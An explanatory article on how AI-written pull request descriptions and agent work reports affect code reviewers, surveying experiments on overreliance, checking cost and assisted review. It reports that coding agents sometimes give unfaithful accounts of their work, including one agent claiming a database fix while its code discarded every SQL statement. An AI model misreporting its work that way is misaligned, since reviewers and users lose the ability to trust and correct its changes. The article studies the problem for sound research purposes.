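# Model-written explanations of code changes and their effect on reviewer trust

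## What a code reviewer is shown and how its effect is measured

In code review, software developers read a colleague's proposed change to a program before it enters the shared copy of the code. Reviewers look for defects (faults that make the program behave wrongly), and teams also value review because it spreads knowledge of the code. The developer who makes a change normally writes a short account of what it does and why, which the reviewer reads together with the code. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and deliver a finished change with little step-by-step direction, now write both the code and the account. Their accounts may help a reviewer find problems in a change, but they may also make a flawed change easier to accept. Telling these two effects apart requires attention to exactly what a study measured.

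### The diff and the text around it

A code reviewer sees a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes, along with other material that is mostly prose about those lines. A commit message is the short text stored with one recorded set of edits. A pull request proposes merging a set of changes into a project, and others review it before the project accepts it. Its description (the title and the text below it) covers the whole set. Google's *Writing good CL descriptions*, where a "CL" is one proposed change, advises authors to state what the change is and why they are making it, including any decisions that the source code does not reflect.

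Coding agents also give their users a work report, which describes what the agent did, checked and achieved. The user may read it before any pull request exists. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when a job runs over several sessions, the agent also depends on such records to pick up the work.

The reviewer ends with a decision. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three options: "comment" leaves feedback without a verdict, "approve" signals that the change is ready to merge, and "request changes" flags problems the author should deal with before merging.

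Experienced reviewers rely heavily on the description. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten of them think aloud through 25 real reviews. The title and description came up in 21 reviews, and the issue tracker, the project's list of reported problems and planned work, came up in 11. Nearly all the reviews began with gathering context, when reviewers formed an expectation of the change and an idea of how it should ideally look. They then compared the code with both. The description has therefore often shaped what reviewers expect to find before they read any code. An earlier study, summarised in *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), found that reviewers most want the description to give the reason for the change.

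### An invented example

Imagine a web shop that charges customers' cards through an outside payment provider. A coding agent opens a pull request with the title "Retry payment request on timeout". The description reads: "The provider sometimes takes more than ten seconds to respond, and the order then fails. This change retries on timeout, up to three attempts." Here is the diff, with a minus sign before the line that the agent removed and plus signs before the lines it added:

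```diff
-    return provider.charge(card, amount)
+    for attempt in range(3):
+        try:
+            return provider.charge(card, amount)
+        except Exception:
+            if attempt == 2:
+                raise
```

The reviewer learns from the description, and could not learn from the diff, that the provider is slow, that orders fail as a result, and that the agent meant to fix this. The word `Exception` appears only in the diff. The example is in Python, where `except Exception` catches practically every error, while `except TimeoutError` would catch only timeouts. A bank's refusal of a card also reaches the program as an error, so the new code submits a refused payment three times.

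The description is literally true, since the code does retry on timeout, but a reader will wrongly take "on timeout" as the full condition. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) have one category for descriptions that leave out significant changes and another for descriptions that claim changes the agent never made. They also recommend three quick checks that spare the reviewer a detailed reading of the diff, and the retry change would pass all of them: the diff isn't empty, the description isn't too brief for the amount of code, and there is no leftover template text.

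### When a model writes both the code and the text

Agents wrote the first drafts of about 110 million GitHub pull requests in September 2026. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026). People may have reworked many of those drafts before review, so the share is a poor measure of how many descriptions reached reviewers exactly as a model wrote them.

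When a change has a human author, the reviewer can draw on more than the text. Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, observed 34 reviews by ten developers at one company. One reviewer noticed that a change's author had owned a test framework for several years and concluded that there would be no need to nag about tests. A reviewer can also ask the author questions. Google's *Navigating a CL in review* recommends asking the developer where to start when a change is so large that its main part is hard to find.

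A model has no track record with the reviewer comparable to a colleague's, and asking it questions works less well. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers still need to orient themselves, but that the code and its accompanying text now have to supply everything a colleague used to. A reviewer can question an agent, but the reply is more generated text and need not reflect why the code came out as it did. The paper makes the same point about a model's written-out reasoning, which may be a plausible invention. It also reports, from workshops with practitioners, that agents sound very sure of a solution but may reverse themselves completely when the user objects. Their even tone also gives the reviewer no hint about which lines deserve the most attention.

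The loss is smaller for a developer who gave the agent its task, since they already know the purpose of the change. But they don't know what the agent did, and the work report is the most convenient place to find out.

### Faithful text and correct code

An explanation is faithful if its claims match what the code does and what the agent did. A reviewer can check this by comparing the explanation with the diff or with the record of commands the agent ran. Bad code can have a faithful explanation, so to check correctness, the reviewer has to compare the diff with what the program should do.

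The table illustrates the four combinations with the retry change, on the assumption that the payment provider recognises a repeated request and charges the card only once.

| | Explanation faithful | Explanation unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Code right** | The code retries only on timeout, and the description gives that condition. The reviewer should approve. | The code retries only on timeout, but the description has it retrying on every error. The reviewer should have the description corrected and then approve. |
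| **Code wrong** | The code retries on every error, and the description gives that condition. The reviewer should request changes to the code. | The code retries on every error, but the description mentions only timeouts. The reviewer should request changes to the code, have the text corrected if it still doesn't match, and check its other claims before relying on them. |

An unfaithful description can cause problems even when the code is right, because the description stays permanently in the project's history, and Google says hundreds of people may read it over the years. A busy reviewer might let it go because it looks harmless, but a developer hunting for the cause of repeated charges two years later would waste time on this change. Google advises rereading the description before submitting, because the code may have changed a lot during review.

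Wrong code with an unfaithful explanation is the most dangerous combination, because a reader who trusts the explanation has no reason to check the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a real case in which a user reported errors about missing database tables, and the agent said it had fixed the database's initialisation. Its code discarded every SQL statement (an instruction to the database), including the one to create a table.

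Wrong code with a faithful explanation can be easy or very hard to catch. The description "Retries on every error" should alarm anyone who has worked with payments. The narrow version of the change, which retries only on timeout and is described that way, is also wrong if we drop the assumption about the provider. A request that times out may still have gone through, and a second attempt then charges the customer twice. The reviewer has to know something about the provider to see this.

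Reviewers don't know in advance which of the four cases they are looking at. If the text and the diff don't match, one of them needs to change, but the mismatch doesn't show which. Looking for a mismatch also takes time and effort, because the reviewer has to check the text's claims against the code. This takes perhaps a minute for seven lines but can take an afternoon for a change across forty files, and a reviewer who thinks the risk is too small to justify that much time will accept the text without checking it.

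### Four outcomes that studies measure

Researchers have measured the effect of explanations on reviewers in at least four ways, and a result on one measure doesn't apply to the others.

Stated trust is what people report when asked. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. The answers show what reviewers believe about their own habits, but the researchers caution that their individual questions are not validated measures of trust. People's beliefs can also differ from their performance. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues that the paper summarises, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

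Agreement is how often a person's decision matches the model's recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is right. Measuring it requires an experiment in which the model makes a definite recommendation, such as approving a change. A single agreement figure combines sensible agreement with a model that is right and overreliance, which is accepting the model's output or claim when it is wrong.

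Approval is the reviewer's formal decision, and its meaning varies from team to team. About three quarters of the reviews that Gullstrand Heander and colleagues observed ended in a positive vote. In roughly half of those, the reviewer also left comments, often about things that still needed fixing. One reviewer said that making the author wait for a second look over a little issue "feels very silly", and trusted the author to fix it. The reviewers whom Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues watched approved only 5 of 25 changes. The two groups used different tools and worked on different projects, and the gap probably has more to do with local custom than with the quality of the code.

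Studies of public projects often use merging as a looser proxy for approval. Gong and colleagues do this when they relate mismatched descriptions to acceptance, and they say that such data cannot establish a cause. A merge doesn't show that anyone reviewed the change, and many AI-written pull requests get no review, according to earlier research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Approval is much more informative when the researchers know which changes are correct. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues had 385 developers accept or reject code revisions and examined correct and incorrect revisions separately.

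Most people think the purpose of code review is to find defects, and the number of defects found is the outcome closest to that purpose. It is laborious to measure because someone has to know which defects the code contains, and nobody has a complete list for a working project. Researchers therefore insert defects into code themselves, called planted defects, and count how many the reviewers report. They also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer who flagged every line would catch every defect.

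### One hundred changes

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team has 100 changes to review, 90 sound and 10 flawed. A model recommends approving all 90 sound changes and 6 of the flawed ones, and it recommends requesting changes on the other 4. One group of reviewers goes through the changes with only these recommendations. A second, equally skilled group also sees a fluent explanation attached to each recommendation.

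Reviewers who see only the recommendations read the code closely and are a little too suspicious, approving 80 of the 90 sound changes. They catch all 4 flawed changes that the model flagged and 4 of the 6 that it missed. The second group, reassured by the explanations, approves 88 of the sound changes. It also catches all 4 flawed changes that the model flagged, but only 2 of the 6 that it missed.

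| | Recommendation only | Recommendation with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes approved (of 100) | 82 | 92 |
| Decisions that agree with the model (of 100) | 86 | 96 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 88 | 94 |
| Defects caught (of 10) | 8 | 6 |

For the first group, the 86 agreements are the 80 sound changes that reviewers and the model both approved, the 4 flawed ones that both rejected, and the 2 flawed ones that both let through. The same sum for the second group is 88 + 4 + 4 = 96. Agreement rose by ten points, while the number of flawed changes let through doubled from 2 to 4.

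Overall accuracy also rises. Sound changes outnumber flawed ones nine to one, so the 8 extra correct approvals outweigh the 2 extra misses. A reviewer who simply copied the model would match the second group's 94 correct decisions but catch only 4 defects.

Whether the explanations helped here depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With them, reviewers made 8 fewer needless requests for changes but missed 2 more defects, so the benefit and harm are equal if a missed defect is four times as harmful as a needless request. A missed typo in a help page may well be less harmful than that, but a missed defect in code that charges customers' cards is almost certainly more harmful.

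## When readers rely on an explanation instead of checking

Seeing how a model reached its answer can help a reader notice a mistake, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Researchers who first attached explanations to AI recommendations mostly hoped the explanations would expose errors. They tested this idea on beer reviews, photographs of meals and mazes. These tasks are very different from reviewing a code change, but the researchers knew the right answer every time and could change one thing at a time.

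### Explanations that raised acceptance

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in many early experiments where explanations seemed to help, the AI was far more accurate than the people. Anything that made people defer to the AI would therefore have raised their scores. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

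Bansal and colleagues picked questions on which the AI did about as well as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases in the reviews or a sentence or two of argument for the LSAT questions.

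On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% for people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% for those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. The explanation barely changed the average because it made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The LSAT questions showed the same pattern.

In the book review task, explanations improved accuracy by 5% on the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise those mistakes unaided, and that they stopped relying on the AI after seeing it make a few obvious ones. If so, explanations are most dangerous when readers could not have found the error themselves.

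### Making people decide first

One response is to make people think before they see the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 participants photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

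In two designs, participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. In three others, they had to commit to an answer they could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The researchers call these obstacles "cognitive forcing functions".

The obstacles helped when the AI had picked the wrong ingredient. Overreliance fell from 64% with the immediate explanations to 48%, and the share of correct picks rose from 8% to 27%. But people still did much worse than participants with no AI, who picked correctly 49% of the time on the same meals. Across all meals, the obstacles made almost no difference (57% correct against 56%), so people lost some accuracy on the meals where the AI was right.

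These figures pool the three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the designs. The figures are therefore stronger evidence for slowing people down in general than for having them decide first. Code reviewers usually read context such as the description before the diff. A team that wanted reviewers to form a view of the diff first would have to change that habit, and the change might be unpopular. In the study, participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

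### When the explanation made checking cheaper

In earlier studies, explanations on their own seemed not to reduce overreliance, or even to increase it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this was because checking the explanation in all those studies took about as much effort as doing the task. Participants needed only around 17 seconds to judge a short beer review, for example, so highlighted words could not save them much time.

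The five experiments, with 731 people, used mazes with four possible exits. An AI named the right exit 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong, so participants could check the answer by following the route.

In small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes (50 by 50), where finding the exit unaided is tedious, it reduced overreliance. The researchers then gave other participants the same route in words ("left, up, right" and so on), which did not reduce overreliance. The written route contained the same information as the highlighted one, but the reader had to trace it through the maze step by step. Pull request descriptions also use words to describe something displayed elsewhere, so this comparison should worry anyone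 who writes them.

Two further results fit the idea that people weigh effort against reward. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze reduced overreliance. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, making the mistake obvious, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

The maze experiments favor explanations in one respect, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong route. A description of a code change won't necessarily contain a visible error when something is wrong, and the description of the retry change in the payment example contains none.

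### Verification as the test of a useful explanation

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes the maze result to the claim that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper compares a good explanation to the "certificate" for a hard computational problem, which makes a proposed solution quick to check even though finding one may take an impractically long search.

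The paper supports the claim with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier experiments, each testing whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In five comparisons, the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, and the team did better in all five. In 21 of the others, the team did not do better. It did better in the remaining three, but it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed, because a recommendation with a confidence score had worked as well.

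Such a clean split deserves some suspicion, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were already published. The maze experiments are stronger support because the researchers deliberately varied how hard checking was and measured the effect.

In this literature, an explanation is "faithful" if it matches the model's actual reasoning, even if it misdescribes the code. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can check the answer. If a model reaches a bad answer for a credible reason, a faithful explanation will reassure the reader. A justification made up afterwards can still be useful if it points to something that shows whether the answer is right.

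Checking also often settles only one side of a question. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, that route fails, but the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, a reviewer can confirm that a change "adds a retry on timeout" by finding the relevant lines, but must read the entire diff to confirm that it "changes nothing else."

### Length, confidence and arguments on both sides

Language models can write explanations that read like a colleague's, and several experiments have measured how these explanations affect readers' confidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si and colleagues had people judge whether claims were true. When people judged wrongly, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was lower with model-written explanations than with retrieved source passages, so source passages can make people overconfident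 too.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were least confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", more confident when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the model expressed high confidence. Readers therefore respond to hedging, but this only helps them if the model hedges when its answer is more likely to be wrong.

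Explanations can raise people's confidence even when their answers are wrong or barely more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), mean confidence on wrong answers rose from 3.46 at baseline to 3.90 with the fullest explanation. However, confidence also tracked accuracy slightly better with the fullest explanation than at baseline, which was the worst condition on that measure. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports no evidence that the kind of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, though the kind of data they were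 judging did.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report the experiment closest to the situation of a reviewer who cannot check the code. They gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, hard enough that few participants could have solved them. Each participant saw eight problems with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and decided which to accept. Each condition had 25 participants.

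| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade without informing. In their data, however, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by only 3.8, so people who saw it did slightly better overall. The result for arguments on both sides is more interesting, since acceptance of right answers rose while acceptance of wrong ones fell from 54.2% to 46.9%. But each condition yielded only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so that fall amounts to roughly seven judgements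 and could easily be chance.

Participants rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful, in 83% of cases. Asking reviewers which descriptions they find helpful may therefore be a poor way to learn which ones help them catch mistakes.

### The cost of checking as a rule

A simplified version of the effort account fits on one line. A reader checks when

(believed chance of error) × (loss if wrong) > (checking cost).

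Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the retry change is faulty. Cleaning up a fault would take 600 minutes, and checking the code properly would take 20. The expected loss from skipping the check is 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes, which is more than 20, so the reviewer checks.

Now suppose the pull request arrives with a long, confident description, and the reviewer's estimate of the chance of error drops to 2%. The expected loss is 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes. Checking still takes 20 minutes, so the reviewer doesn't check. But if the description also points to the one line that decides which errors trigger a retry, and this cuts checking time to 8 minutes, the reviewer checks despite feeling reassured, because 12 is more than 8. The same description can discourage checking by reassuring the reviewer and encourage it by making it faster, and the net result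 depends on which effect is larger. Interfaces that put evidence next to each claim are meant to reduce checking time.

Whether the reviewer was wrong to skip the check in the middle case depends on the real chance of error, which the description may not have changed. If changes with such descriptions are faulty only 2% of the time, skipping the check saves 20 minutes and loses an average of 12 to missed faults. If the rate is still 5%, the average loss is 30 minutes, so the reassured reviewer ends up 10 minutes worse off on average.

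So some overreliance is reasonable. A reviewer who correctly stops checking when the chance of a fault is down to 2% will still approve a faulty change one time in fifty, and an experiment would count each of those approvals as overreliance. Fok and Weld object to this way of scoring people. They argue that if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for the person to defer to the AI, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

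The rule explains the older results fairly well. Highlighted words in a beer review barely make the AI's answer easier to check, while a highlighted route through a large maze makes it much easier. With a higher bonus, people lose more by being wrong. The obstacles in the meal experiment work differently, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that they make going along with the AI take more effort.

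Buçinca and colleagues hold the rival view that people rarely weigh each case. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. The written maze routes count against a strong version of this view, because people who saw them overrelied on the AI about as much as people who saw no explanation. A list of left and right turns doesn't sound as intelligent as a well-written paragraph, though.

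*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) gives the rival view some support. The survey analysed 527 accounts by researchers who program, each describing one task done with an AI tool. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code to assess it. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation had no reliable connection to the checks they reported, but it was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Each account is a recollection of a single episode, so the survey cannot show what caused the confidence. Still, if the believed chance of error, the first number in the rule, comes from a general feeling about the tool, it may have little to do with the change under review.

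### Comments that raised adoption of correct code

Two experiments from 2025 examined this question with code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) studied comments, the plain-language notes that programmers write in code. They gave each participant one of five JavaScript problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. Participants worked on the problem alone for up to ten minutes, then received a ChatGPT solution with or without comments and could use as much of it as they liked. The analysis covers 173 programmers.

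The solo attempt in effect made people think through the problem themselves. In pilot tests without it, many people copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the problem.

The researchers measured adoption by how closely participants' final code resembled the AI's, excluding comments. Code from participants who had seen comments was more similar to the AI's (a coefficient of 0.336 on a combined similarity score, p = 0.027). The researchers detected no difference between experienced programmers and novices in how much they responded to comments. Participants' stated attitudes towards AI code generators didn't predict adoption.

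The effect is modest. Judging by the test statistic for the paper's whole statistical model, comments and expertise together account for only about 5% of the variation in similarity. The paper reports the model's p-value as 0.46, which would mean no evidence of any effect, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.046, so the printed value is almost certainly missing a zero.

More adoption could not mean more overreliance in this study, because every AI solution was correct. A participant who copied an entire solution without reading it would have submitted working code. The participants most at risk of submitting broken code were those who kept a broken attempt of their own.

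For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether comments made the code easier to check or merely reassured participants. Either effect would increase adoption when the code is correct. If the code were faulty, only readers who checked it would reject it. Li and colleagues suggest that comments make code easier for novices to understand and act as a sign of quality for experts, which would be one effect for each group. Telling the two effects apart requires faulty code and inaccurate comments, as in a later experiment on assertions.

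### Business users who could not see the code

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, used flawed work. They asked marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming experience to assess an AI's analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company. The AI wrote and ran code for eight tasks, such as explaining sudden peaks in sales. Participants saw only descriptions of the methods and results, which the researchers edited where necessary to match the code and suit readers without technical training.

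The conditions favoured careful reading. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, participants had to restate its methods in their own words, and the top three earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Even so, the first ten participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws in the analyses, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad business decisions.

Participants needed no technical knowledge to spot many of those flaws. In one task the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. This was clear from the description, and 5 of 10 participants noticed. Most missed that the analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, a factor marketing people know about. Participants were better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions.

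A second survey, with 18 new participants, tested two changes to the text. One version split the description into clearly marked steps, and 8 of the 9 people who saw it caught the pricing flaw. The other added two alternative methods for each step, and only 4 of 9 caught the flaw. But on half of the tasks, people who saw the version with alternatives found the most flaws. With nine people per version, these results are only weak evidence that layout matters.

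It is hard to tell from these results whether participants overrelied on the descriptions in the usual sense, because they listed flaws and never had to accept or reject an analysis. No one assessed the analyses without a description, so the experiment doesn't show that the descriptions caused participants to miss flaws. It does show that readers can miss flaws even when the description is faithful, they are suspicious, and they are rewarded for finding mistakes.

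The checking-cost rule doesn't fully explain this result. The warnings should have raised the believed chance of error and the bonus raised the stakes, so the rule predicts that people would check. They apparently did, but they still missed most of the errors. The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. Removing that assumption means multiplying the left side by the chance that checking would reveal the error. If our reviewer would recognise the payment fault only three times in ten, the 30 minutes at stake fall to 9, and a 20-minute check is no longer worth making, even for someone the description did not reassure.

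## Reviewers given a model's review of code with planted defects

Unlike the business users in Virk and Liu's study, who had only the text to go on, professional developers can also read and run the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) gave developers programs containing planted defects and counted how many they found with and without a model's review. The review pointed out problems, so it differs from a description that presents a change as finished. But few other studies of model-written text measure how many defects people find.

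### One task with three kinds of help

The analysis covers 72 reviews by 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience. Each developer reviewed up to three small Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch or a to-do list. The programs ranged from 75 to 528 lines, and developers reviewed them in full rather than as diffs.

The researchers planted 48 defects. Going by the paper's percentages, only 14 were functional, meaning they made the program behave wrongly. In one, a number converter used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which are base 16. The other 34 made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating code or leaving documentation that didn't match it. The researchers avoided very obvious faults, such as those that crash the program.

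In one condition, developers reviewed the program without help. In another, they started from comments by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), which they could keep, edit or delete before adding their own. In the third, they started from a complete review that named every planted defect and nothing else. The researchers wrote the complete reviews, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told developers that a model had produced them.

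| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the supplied review (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the developer's final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted defects found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in own review, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the problems that ChatGPT raised. Their final reviews were longer and listed more problems than those of developers working alone, but included no more of the planted defects. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

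"No more" is imprecise because there were so few reviews. Given the standard error that Tufano and colleagues report, ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a given planted defect.

Two outside developers rated the problems for severity on a scale from 1 to 3. The planted defects averaged 2.2, the additional problems that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and those from ChatGPT's review averaged 1.6. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT's review helped people report more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. They use "high-severity" for the planted defects as a group, most of which would not have made a program misbehave.

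### What the complete review isolates

Developers may do badly with ChatGPT's review because of the model's mistakes or because of how they use its output. The complete review removes the model's mistakes, so it isolates how developers use the output. Developers given this review kept practically every comment, and so reported practically every planted defect. But they didn't finish any sooner, and spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for developers who wrote theirs from scratch. Tufano and colleagues suggest this is because people still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

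The complete review can't show whether developers would have rejected a false comment, because it contained none. The 89% for ChatGPT's review measures agreement, which would be worrying only if many of those comments were wrong. A condition with deliberately false comments would have been very informative.

### Attention without added confidence

Tufano and colleagues also conclude that developers looked mostly where the supplied review pointed. Unaided developers commented on 484 different lines across all their reviews, compared with 407 for those given the complete review and 371 for those given ChatGPT's. Developers typically commented on about the same number of lines per review in all three conditions, so those given a review overlapped more in the lines they chose.

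The study's design accounts for some of that overlap. Developers who reviewed the same program with ChatGPT's help started from identical comments and kept most of them, so their final reviews would have overlapped even if each had searched the rest of the program thoroughly.

The number of planted defects found is better evidence. ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of them on average, and unaided developers found about half. If developers given ChatGPT's review had also found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reached about 71%, but they reached only 50%. The researchers think the comments narrowed people's search. The reviews may also have covered mostly defects that developers would have found anyway, in which case we should expect developers to reach 50% even if they searched as hard as ever.

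The results for the complete review give some reason to doubt that the narrowing was strong. Developers who received it added about 5.6 problems to the 4 supplied. Unaided developers reported 7.7 problems, of which roughly 2 were planted defects, so they also found between 5 and 6 others. Developers given a list of real defects apparently kept looking for more.

Still, a review could redirect attention without making anyone more trusting. Suppose a developer has 40 minutes for a review and receives nine comments that take two minutes each to check. That leaves 22 minutes for everything the comments don't mention. A more suspicious developer who spends three minutes on each comment is better protected against false comments, but has only 13 minutes left to find what the comments omit.

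The confidence scores barely differed between conditions, which fits this account. However, developers rated their confidence in their own finished review, so the scores are only indirect evidence of their trust in the model.

The researchers recommend, but didn't test, showing the generated review after people have submitted their own comments. This order resembles the "decide first" design in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment.

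### A summary first or help on request

Developers may not want to wait for an assistant's comments. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) tested two arrangements at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees each reviewed two real pull requests from the company's code. For one, an assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini began with a summary of the change and a list of possible problems. For the other, it responded only when the reviewer asked a question. The researchers included the second arrangement partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that highlighted lines can draw people away from the rest of the code.

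Most participants preferred to have the summary and review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some said they would rather ask for help when they knew the code well or wanted to stay in control. One participant would let the AI do most of the work on small, low-risk changes.

Another participant liked having a large change broken down at the start but worried about getting "a bit colored" by the suggested improvements and missing something else. This person proposed a third arrangement, in which the assistant summarises the change, the reviewer looks for problems, and the assistant then says whether there are any more. This would delay the assistant's findings, but the reviewer would still read the summary first, and that can also shape what a reviewer expects to find.

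The study measured preferences and impressions but did not count defects, so it doesn't show which arrangement produces better reviews. As in the meal experiment, people may prefer an arrangement that isn't the best one for them.

### A model trained to criticise code

In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, the model found slightly fewer planted defects than the people it was helping. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that found more than people did. OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and uses the ratings to train it, so training can reward errors that the contractors miss. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques that quote code and describe what is wrong with it. They built on OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), in which people found flaws in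 text summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques.

To create test cases, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. Other contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, spending around 50 minutes on each example. Some wrote their critiques from scratch, and others started from a critique by CriticGPT, which they could edit. Finally, contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and judged whether each one caught the inserted bug and whether it contained invented problems.

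Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than unaided contractors. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews and, to a lesser extent, to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone.

A generated review made no difference to the defects found in one experiment and a large difference in the other. In both, though, the person and model together did about as well as whichever of them was better alone. The person was better than ChatGPT's review, but worse than CriticGPT or the complete review that Tufano and colleagues supplied.

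People who edited CriticGPT's critiques often removed comments and less often wrote new ones. As a result, their critiques contained fewer false problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone, so they failed to remove some of the model's false problems. Longer critiques were more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to report one that didn't exist.

Raters also preferred assisted critiques to unassisted ones 60% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs. They preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unassisted ones 63% of the time, so there is no sign that human editing made the critiques more popular.

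Nearly all of this code contained a bug, which made the critic's job easier. McAleese and colleagues also ran a harder test, using difficult programming-contest problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the contest's tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic, an early version, couldn't find the bugs.

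### Criticism and justification

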